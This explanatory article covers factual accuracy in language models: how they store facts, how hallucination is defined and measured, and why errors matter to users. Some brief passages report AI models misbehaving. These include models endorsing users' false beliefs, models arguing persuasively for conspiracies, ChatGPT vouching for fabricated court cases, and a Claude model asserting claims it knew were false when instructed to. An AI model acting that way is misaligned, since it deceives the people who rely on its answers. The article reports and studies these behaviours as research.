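# Factual accuracy in language models: why it matters and how its failures are studied

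## How a language model comes to store and state facts

Factuality is the agreement between a language model's output and the world. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A user who asks for the capital of Wales will usually get "Cardiff", even with web search switched off, although no programmer entered that fact. The answer comes from the weights. Some false answers also come from the weights and are just as fluent, and researchers call these hallucinations.

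### Predicting the next token

Everything a language model writes comes from one repeated operation, next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model has a fixed vocabulary of them (about 50,000 for GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI), and for any stretch of text it computes how probable each one is as the continuation. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

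$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

To produce a sentence, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives what has become a standard example. After the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably predicts "Seattle". The model uses the same mechanism to finish a joke or a recipe. Here, it just assigns a higher probability to "Seattle" than to "Boston".

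The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make that token slightly more probable next time. Many web pages mention the Space Needle close to the word "Seattle". Weights that link the two give better predictions on those pages, so training tends to produce this link, which is called a factual association.

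The training score depends on whether the model's prediction matches the text, not on whether the text is true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that web collections of trillions of tokens contain a good deal of fabricated and outdated material.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a current version of the process. It comes from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes its data and code. The team's largest model was first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, meaning software wrote or rewrote them. The team attributes most of the model's knowledge to this first stage. A shorter stage, called mid-training, continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully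 selected text.

After pretraining, a model continues documents, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. In post-training, developers teach it to answer. They train it on demonstrations of good responses and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. For the largest K2-Horizon model, one of the five areas of reinforcement learning combined instruction following with abstention, which means declining to answer or saying it does not know.

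Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training and found that it did not change where they store factual knowledge, although it adapted existing representations and added new ones. This suggests that models store most facts during pretraining, and that post-training has more to do with whether and how they state them.

### The transformer as a grid

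Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Meng and colleagues draw the computation as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer, or stage of processing. Each cell holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the computation. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, and each of its vectors contains 6,144 numbers.

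Each token enters at the left edge as an embedding, a learned vector for that token. Every layer then adds two contributions to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, and $m$ comes from its MLP sublayer. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to a running total, the residual stream. This is convenient for researchers, who can delete or replace a single contribution and watch what happens to the answer. (Causal tracing, for example, damages the input and then restores single internal states to see which ones bring the right answer back.)

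An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors. In the Space Needle prompt, the vector at "Needle" can therefore take in "Space" but not "located", which comes later. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) notes that no other component passes information between positions. The prediction depends on the vector at the last token, "of", a word with no connection to Seattle, so attention heads must carry information about the Space Needle to that position.

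The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, often called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies that by a second matrix. In GPT-2, the attention heads in the same layer add their output to the vector first, so the MLP at "Needle" can respond to the whole name and not just its last word.

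After the final layer, the model converts the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues studied models such as GPT-2, which have a single MLP in each layer. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead. In the largest K2-Horizon model, every layer after the third has 192 small MLPs, of which the model activates eight for any given token, plus one that it always uses. The grid and the running total remain the same, but findings about where the older models store a fact may not carry over unchanged.

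### Triples, and facts from outside the model

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. Knowledge bases, the databases that hold facts in this form, contain millions of triples that researchers can easily turn into test questions with known answers. However, the format oversimplifies some facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took their test facts from the prose of Wikipedia articles and treated each as a whole proposition, because the relation between two entities there is often too complex for a short label.

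Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book question is one it must answer that way. Some systems instead give the model text to read. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) describes an early one, DrQA, which finds relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and then extracts an answer from them. Relevant passages can help even a model that was not trained to use them. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), summarizing the 2020 paper, reports that they significantly improved the answers of BERT, a Google model from 2018.

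*KARLA* (2026) takes this separation further. Its language model handles the wording but fetches factual values from a knowledge base of triples. An editor can correct the knowledge base without any retraining, and a reader can trace each value to its entry. But the paper acknowledges that retrieval alone does not stop a model from relying on facts in its weights, so errors in those facts remain a problem for systems with search.

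### Language models as knowledge bases

The study of parametric knowledge took its present form in 2019. At the time, building a knowledge base from text required a chain of programs, many of which needed labelled training data, and errors spread from one to the next. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed querying a language model directly. For their test, LAMA, they turned subject-relation-object triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object.

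BERT-large, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it, performed best. On the main set of about 34,000 facts, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names to entities. BERT-large's result was surprising for a model that nobody had trained to store facts, though always guessing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22%. The model scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities, but only 1.4% on a separate set of birth dates. Petroni and colleagues warned that it might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

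They had written one template by hand for each relation, and they called their scores a lower bound because another wording might draw out more. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, assembled 328 phrasings for 38 relations and checked whether a model's answers stayed the same across phrasings. BERT-large gave the same answer to two phrasings of a query only 61.1% of the time, even though it could choose only among objects that fitted the relation, which made the test easier. It correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, when the sentence used "was born in", but it answered Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for a third phrasing.

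This was a problem for anyone hoping to replace a database with a language model, since a database should return the same entry however the user phrases the request. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT to give matching predictions across phrasings, but this raised consistency only from 58.2% to 64.0%.

BERT is long obsolete, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same instability when it tested 13 later models with reworded questions. The tests included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

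| Model and test | Right on the original wording | Right on at least one wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fill-in-the-blank (Elazar and colleagues) | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (Faghih and colleagues) | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |

The two tests differ too much for their levels to be comparable, but the spread is similar. The spread is easy to miss because average accuracy hardly changes. With rewording, GPT-4.1 gained roughly as many questions as it lost, so it scored 37.4% averaged over all wordings, against 38.3% on the original.

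This probably explains part of an apparent disagreement. Calderon and colleagues compared performance on two styles of phrasing in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. They compared distributions over many facts and sampled eight answers to each question, which smooths out close calls. Faghih and colleagues followed individual questions and took a single answer to each wording. *PROOF* (2026) doesn't fit this explanation, because it found that the prompt can change overall accuracy even when the facts and answer options stay fixed. An instruction to be concise lowered the overall accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by 26.5 points and raised that of an IBM Granite model by almost 15.

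Researchers still treat language models as knowledge bases, but they now prompt a model recursively rather than test it on a prepared list. They start from one entity, ask for facts about it, and then do the same for the entities in the answers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) justifies this method on the grounds that a fixed benchmark cannot reveal anything outside its own scope. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 million facts drawn from GPT-4.1 in this way. It found that accuracy was significantly lower than earlier benchmarks had suggested and that inconsistency was again a major problem.

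### Three ways to be wrong

A model can be wrong because it lacks a fact, fails to produce a fact it has, or answers when it should not. All three failures occurred in BERT. For about a third of the triples, no phrasing produced the right object, and Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that much of the material was not in the model. In other cases, like Pauw's birthplace, one phrasing worked and the next failed, though a single success can also be a lucky guess. BERT also had to fill the blank whether or not its weights held anything relevant.

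Calderon and colleagues call a fact missing from a model's weights an empty shelf, and one that is stored but cannot be reached a lost key. They first test whether a fact is encoded, meaning stored in the weights. They give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the object, and either see whether it can supply the rest or end the passage with a direct question. They then test whether the model can recall encoded facts by asking differently worded questions, both from subject to object and from object to subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall a quarter or more. Wikipedia is a favourable test, and the share of facts not encoded may be larger for more obscure material. More training data or a bigger model can add missing facts, while fixing recall failures requires better use of what the weights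 already contain.

Whether a model answers when it should abstain is a separate matter from how many facts it knows, because a model with the same knowledge can attempt many questions or few. Faghih and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on part of SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 answered 39.4% of the questions correctly and 50.0% incorrectly, and left 10.6% unattempted. GPT-4o answered 20.9% correctly and 25.5% incorrectly, and left 53.6% unattempted. Both models got about 45% of the questions they attempted right, so GPT-4o gave fewer wrong answers because it attempted fewer questions.

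## Why factual accuracy matters in models that people rely on

Factual errors matter more in everyday use than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer does no damage because nobody acts on it. The case for worrying about them rests on four claims: many people ask language models for facts, they often cannot tell when an answer is false, some false answers do harm, and web search does not remove the need for a model to hold facts correctly in its weights. Surveys document usage well, but most studies of harm count wrong answers without examining what happens when people act on them.

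### How many people ask

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). People also use ChatGPT to draft emails and write code, so that number doesn't show how many of them want a fact. In late 2026, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, gave a more useful figure when he said that search-like queries on ChatGPT had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI did not disclose which Google figure it used, or for what period or region. In mid-2025, the search-data company Ahrefs estimated the share at about 12%. OpenAI also reportedly counts only questions that trigger a web search, so its figure leaves out everything ChatGPT answers from its weights alone.

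Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. About four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who never use a chatbot still read model-written answers.

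In polls, between two and three in ten US adults say they turn to AI for health information, depending on the question. A poll by the health-policy research group KFF found that about three in ten had done so in the past year, while about eight in ten had gone to a doctor or other professional, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). So most people still have a professional to correct a chatbot's mistakes, but some don't. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that in a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to.

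Dependence on chatbots for news is lower still. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% of respondents worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. Many people therefore ask models for facts, but far fewer have no other source.

### Whether users notice errors

People who use chatbots tend to think well of them. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Neither finding is strong evidence that the answers are accurate, because a false answer can feel helpful and people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them.

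Experiments provide better evidence, though they measure different things. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, say that researchers often conflate skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or needs checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). They are right to separate these, because someone in a hurry may doubt an answer and use it anyway.

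In a 2026 experiment, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands independently varied whether a chatbot's answers were fluent or curt and whether they were true or false. Users rated the fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Because these two chatbots differed in both wording and accuracy, the result doesn't show that people can't tell true from false. Users may have noticed some of the errors and lowered their ratings for them, but raised them for the style. Either way, fluent wording made up for false information in users' ratings, and today's chatbots write fluently by default.

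McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a related experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared set and received a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Since every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style also makes true answers more credible. It probably does, in which case the style makes people more likely to believe both true and false answers but no worse at telling them apart.

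Liao and Sundar also varied how easily people could check. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a verification button, and some had to press one before going on. The icon alone made no difference to trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it. Part of the drop in trust may come from the kind of person who chooses to check. Checking is also rarely as easy as pressing a button next to the answer and getting a ready-made verdict.

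It is hard to know how often people check answers outside an experiment. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Four percent of all respondents, or a little under half of those users, said they always or often click through from a chatbot's news answer to the original source. For search engines, the figure was 19% of all respondents. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to give verification as a reason. All of this is self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are.

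*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, found that participants taking a difficult quiz were less likely to fall for a chatbot's errors when it was polite. Training a model to be warmer, however, can make its answers less accurate. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound more empathetic. Exame's *Chatbots simpáticos podem dar mais respostas erradas, segundo estudo de Oxford* (2026) reports that the warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Versions trained to be colder did about as well as the originals, so retraining itself did not cause the decline.

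Readers have rough ways of judging most other sources, such as checking who published a page or treating clumsy spelling as a bad sign. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys such strategies and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for them. A chatbot's spelling is just as good when its answer is wrong. Its track record also helps little, because it can be right about a famous building and wrong about an obscure one in the next sentence.

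In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than those that argued against it. The models were allowed to lie, so the study is about deliberate persuasion rather than hallucination, but it suggests that readers' good sense is a weak safeguard against a fluent case for something false. When the researchers followed up with accurate information, the effect reversed.

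The experiments support a modest version of the claim. Style affects what people believe, and true answers have less of an advantage than one would like. The argument depends on how often users catch ordinary errors in everyday use, which is still unknown.

### What the errors do

Costello and colleagues note that earlier studies of persuasion found few falsehoods when models discussed well-known topics. An audit of medical answers in the journal *BMJ Open*, by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, fits that pattern. They put 50 questions to each of five chatbots and judged half of the 250 answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which are widely written about, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports that 58% of Grok's answers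 were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. With 50 questions each, Grok gave only four more problematic answers than Meta AI, so the ranking means very little.

The figure of half also needs care, because it counts incomplete answers as well as false ones. Tiller and colleagues made some of the questions adversarial, wording them to invite a bad answer. For example, "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" assumes that some are. Real patients do ask such questions, but not half the time. The models also dated from early 2025, so the figure is a poor estimate of what a user would get today. The finding that most likely still holds is that the chatbots rarely refused to answer and often backed their answers with incomplete or invented references.

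Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and her colleagues examined 107 ChatGPT answers about the 2024 US election, collected on 25 October, shortly before the vote, from GPT-4o mini, the free version at the time. In an interview for WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026), Jang said that nearly 10% of the answers were inaccurate. The errors included naming Roy Cooper as a candidate for re-election as governor of North Carolina and, in some answers, Joe Biden as a candidate for president, three months after he had withdrawn. Jang argues that accuracy is too narrow a standard, because an answer can be factually correct and still confuse a voter by leaving out important context. The sample is small, covering one day and one model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and nobody knows whether any of the answers changed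 a vote.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test of how well chatbots answer questions about current events. Journalists at 22 public-service media organizations graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots compete with them for readers. The 45% figure also includes sourcing faults, so the 20% figure is a better measure of factual accuracy.

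All three studies graded answers, but none followed what readers did next. Court records can show such consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had confirmed that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The false citations came to light because opposing counsel looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. Most settings have no opposing counsel to check, so court cases don't measure how often people rely on false answers.

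The lawyer's way of checking is not unusual. A third of the people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a source is.

Supporters of the argument can point out that even a low error rate can cause harm on a large scale. Suppose that one ChatGPT user in a hundred asks a medical question in a given week, and that one answer in a thousand is bad enough to hurt someone who follows it. These numbers are invented, but they would give 12,000 dangerous answers a week. A critic can reply that this ignores the alternatives. People who don't ask a chatbot ask a search engine, a relative or nobody, and they can end up misinformed that way too. If chatbots are wrong less often than whatever they replace, the same arithmetic favours chatbots. Counting errors can't settle the disagreement, because both views depend on what users would otherwise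 have believed.

Even if chatbots are more accurate on average, their errors may be harder to correct. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay on AI hallucinations as a form of misinformation, argues that fact-checking and similar remedies often assume a communicator with an intention, such as someone spreading a rumour. A hallucination has no such person behind it for a fact-checker to address. It may also appear only once, in a private conversation, where fact-checkers can't find it. Developers therefore have a reason to fix errors in the model itself, since few other people can catch them.

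### Whether search makes stored facts unnecessary

A sceptic could agree that factual accuracy matters but see no reason to study what a model holds in its weights, because a system that can look facts up doesn't need to remember them. The Free Press Journal reports that ChatGPT already searches the web to keep its answers to health and finance questions current. Search could also have prevented several of the errors described above. A model whose training data ended before Biden withdrew cannot have his withdrawal in its weights, but it could have found the news through a search. One query to a legal database would have shown that the decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca* were invented. The sceptic would therefore favour KARLA's design, which keeps the facts in a database.

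The sceptic is right about events that happen after training, since better storage cannot capture them. The same is true of figures that change weekly. Search is probably also more efficient than better storage for very obscure facts.

But unless the developer forces a search for every message, the model's own output determines whether one happens, and a model that produces a false answer with high confidence is less likely to trigger one. Some requests also give no sign that a search would help. Suppose a traveller asks for a packing list and mentions that she is taking doxycycline, an antibiotic that makes the skin burn more easily in the sun. A good answer adds sunscreen and explains why, but the model will usually do this only if its weights already link the drug to sunburn, because a packing list doesn't look like a medical question.

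The model must then judge the pages that the search returns. Web pages can contradict one another or be false, so what the model has already learned affects which page it follows. The assistants in the broadcasters' study drew on web sources, yet the journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as claims that the cited page did not support. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. More than one repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subject. Full Fact chose claims that had already fooled people, so its test is weak evidence of how often search goes wrong in general, but it shows that publishing a correction is not enough to stop chatbots from repeating a false claim.

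References that a model produces from memory are often inaccurate. The *BMJ Open* audit cites earlier work on more than 500 citations from ChatGPT, ScholarGPT and DeepSeek. Only 32% were accurate, and almost half were at least partly fabricated. An invented reference is particularly unhelpful because it looks like a source that a careful reader could use to check the answer.

Calderon and colleagues argue that facts a model can produce directly, without extra reasoning, are especially valuable when it has to include many of them in a longer text. A two-page biography may contain fifty facts. Looking up each one would take time and money, and in practice most systems search for a few and rely on the model for the rest.

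So the objection holds when a user asks outright for a single recent or obscure fact, but not for the model's decision to search, its reading of the results, or most of the sentences in a long answer. Better search tools will shrink this second group, but they probably can't eliminate it.

### Why researchers study the problem

Papers on factual knowledge give several reasons for the work, and those reasons don't all lead to the same kind of research. The simplest is reliability, meaning that users should get fewer false answers. Calderon and colleagues argue that this requires finding the cause of an error before trying to fix it. In their example, a model is asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis). A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but can't recall it. A team that mistakes one cause for the other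 could spend a great deal on a larger model and see little improvement.

Another motive is keeping models up to date. Presidents leave office and companies change their names, but a model's weights stay the same after training. Retraining a large model to change one fact is very expensive, so Meng and colleagues looked for a way to edit a single factual association directly. KARLA's editable database serves the same purpose. Such methods do not necessarily make a model more accurate overall, because someone still has to know which facts are wrong.

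Some researchers care less about how many of a model's answers are right than about whether users can tell which ones are. This depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One model might answer 80% of questions correctly but sound equally sure of every answer, while another answers 70% correctly but flags most of its wrong answers. The first is better for casual curiosity, but a nurse checking a dose would be safer with the second because she would know when to look the number up. Since people are poor at judging an answer's accuracy from its style, a reliable signal of doubt might do more good than a few extra points of accuracy.

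Some of the work is motivated by scientific curiosity. Transformers develop their way of storing facts during training, without anyone designing it. Meng and colleagues open their paper by asking where a large language model stores facts, and Geva and colleagues study how the model retrieves them. Calderon and colleagues compare facts that surface only after step-by-step reasoning with the human experience of having a name on the tip of one's tongue. The analogy is loose, but it suggests why people find the subject interesting apart from any practical use. A good account of how a model stores a fact may turn out to be useless for correcting it, and an engineer may manage to change the fact without understanding how it was stored.

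### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should behave, and both ask for more than correct answers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asks for more caution, and a clearer statement of uncertainty, where a mistake could have serious consequences.

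The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A model needs to know this, as well as how likely its answer is to be right, to decide whether to attempt a question. Two models could both follow the Model Spec and still behave very differently, with one answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong and the other only when it is 95% sure.

Anthropic presents factual accuracy as a matter of honesty in its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has, so excessive hedging would also be a fault. This standard is demanding because it requires a model to have some usable measure of its own confidence and to word its answers accordingly.

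Practice has lagged behind these documents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a wrong answer, hedged or not, below no answer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, two months after a version of the Model Spec that contained this ranking. When Faghih and colleagues tested the model on SimpleQA, it still gave more wrong answers than right ones and seldom abstained.

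## What counts as a factuality failure and how it is measured

Researchers could count GPT-4.1's wrong answers on SimpleQA because each question has one short answer. Most of what a chatbot writes is harder to grade. A summary may repeat a mistake from the document it summarizes, an answer may have been true last year but not now, and a reference may look normal but cite an article that doesn't exist. Researchers have several terms for these failures and don't use them consistently.

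### Factuality and its neighbours

A factual statement is true of the world, whereas a faithful one matches a source that the user or a search tool has supplied. Suppose a user uploads a press release that gives the wrong founding year for a company and asks for a summary. A summary that repeats the year is faithful but not factual. Silently correcting the year would make the summary factual but unfaithful, and would mislead a user who wanted to know what the press release claimed. A good assistant would report the year as given and point out the mistake.

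A model can make factual errors by accurately learning popular myths from its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for such errors with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. An answer counted as truthful if it stated no falsehood, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" to every question.

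A model is honest when its statements match what it takes to be true, so a model that repeats a myth it learned as fact is honest but wrong. A model can also state falsehoods knowingly, which more knowledge would not fix. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its other recent models to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, lists separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises, hallucinations about the input, and honesty. The honesty test, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

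Calibration is about confidence. If $q$ is the confidence a model attaches to an answer, perfect calibration means

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

A calibrated model is right on three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. If a model guesses a date with 20% confidence and happens to be right, the answer is factual and the low confidence was not a mistake. You need a large batch of answers to tell whether a model is calibrated. Calibration also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that gets 40% of its answers right and claims 40% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated.

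Some correct answers become false when the world changes. NATO had 31 members until Sweden joined in March 2024, so the answer "31" has been wrong since then, though "31 as of 2023" is still correct. Test designers mostly avoid this problem. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, uses only facts that don't change and questions that specify a date, such as who was the US president in 1995.

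Other questions contain a false assumption. Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, so any year is a wrong answer to "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" Saying "I don't know" states nothing false, but it leaves the user believing he won two, so the model has to correct the assumption rather than just abstain.

### How surveys divide hallucination

The word "hallucination" originally referred to output that was unfaithful to its source. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a fluent translation unconnected to the source sentence. Researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In Brunello's example, the source says that apples can be green, yellow or red. "Apples can only be blue" is intrinsic, and "All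 apples are delicious" is extrinsic.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out that an extrinsic hallucination can be true. Calling a true statement a hallucination makes sense for a summary, where even a true addition is a fault, but less sense for a closed-book question, which has no source. The paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. This contradicts the correct answer rather than a source document, so a term for unfaithfulness is being used for factual error.

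A newer division, which both surveys take from Huang and colleagues, separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations include contradictions of known facts and fabrications that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations include ignoring an instruction, misreporting the supplied text and reasoning inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish conflicts with the user's input, conflicts with the model's own earlier text and conflicts with world knowledge. An example of the second category is an answer about the basketball commissioner Adam Silver that starts calling him Stern, the name of his predecessor.

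The surveys' categories are broad. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, a model counts as hallucinating if it answers a question it should have translated, or if it calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. These mistakes have little in common with an invented court case, and a remedy for one is unlikely to help with the others.

Researchers also disagree about whether claims that nobody can check count as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues count all of them to keep the rule clear, but acknowledge that others would exempt something like a plausible idea for a research paper. An invented citation can be checked, because a search of the journal can show that the cited article doesn't exist.

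*HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, separates hallucination from factuality and classifies SimpleQA as a test of factuality. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the approach as looking for contradictions with the model's input or training data. On this view, a model that repeats a widespread myth or an outdated count of NATO members from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction usefully isolates what the model made up, but it is hard to apply because few developers publish their training data.

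Brunello concludes that the field has no measurable definition of hallucination. Most uses of the term do cover plausible, confidently stated falsehoods or unsupported claims. Beyond that shared meaning, a benchmark's scoring rule is a better guide to what it measures than the word in its title.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Some people object to the word "hallucination". Brunello quotes the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which defines hallucinations as "perception-like experiences that occur without an external stimulus". A model that gives the wrong birth date for a painter isn't perceiving anything. The main argument for keeping the word is that it is already in common use.

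Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for the term "confabulation". In neurology, the word means filling a gap in memory with a false recollection, without intending to deceive and often without realizing that anything is wrong. The comparison works well for a chatbot that supplies a plausible date for an obscure event, but less well for an unfaithful summary, because the right information is in the prompt. It also suggests that a normal process has broken down, whereas a language model predicts the next token in the same way whether the result is true or false.

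In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater borrow the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while the bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. They argue that "hallucination" and "confabulation" wrongly suggest a system that tries to describe the world and sometimes fails, when ChatGPT is designed only to produce convincing text. But if they are right, ChatGPT's true answers are bullshit too, because the term describes how the text was produced. It therefore can't be used to separate false answers from true ones, which anyone measuring errors needs to do.

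The charge that models are indifferent to truth can also be partly tested. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models consistently overstated it, but their more confident answers were right more often. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the answers a model repeated most often were the most likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. These results suggest that the models have some sensitivity to truth, but Hicks and colleagues could reply that well-documented facts produce both steadier and more accurate text, and the SimpleQA results don't rule that out.

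### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Annotators working for OpenAI had to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. The annotators also checked responses from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one response was wrong. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

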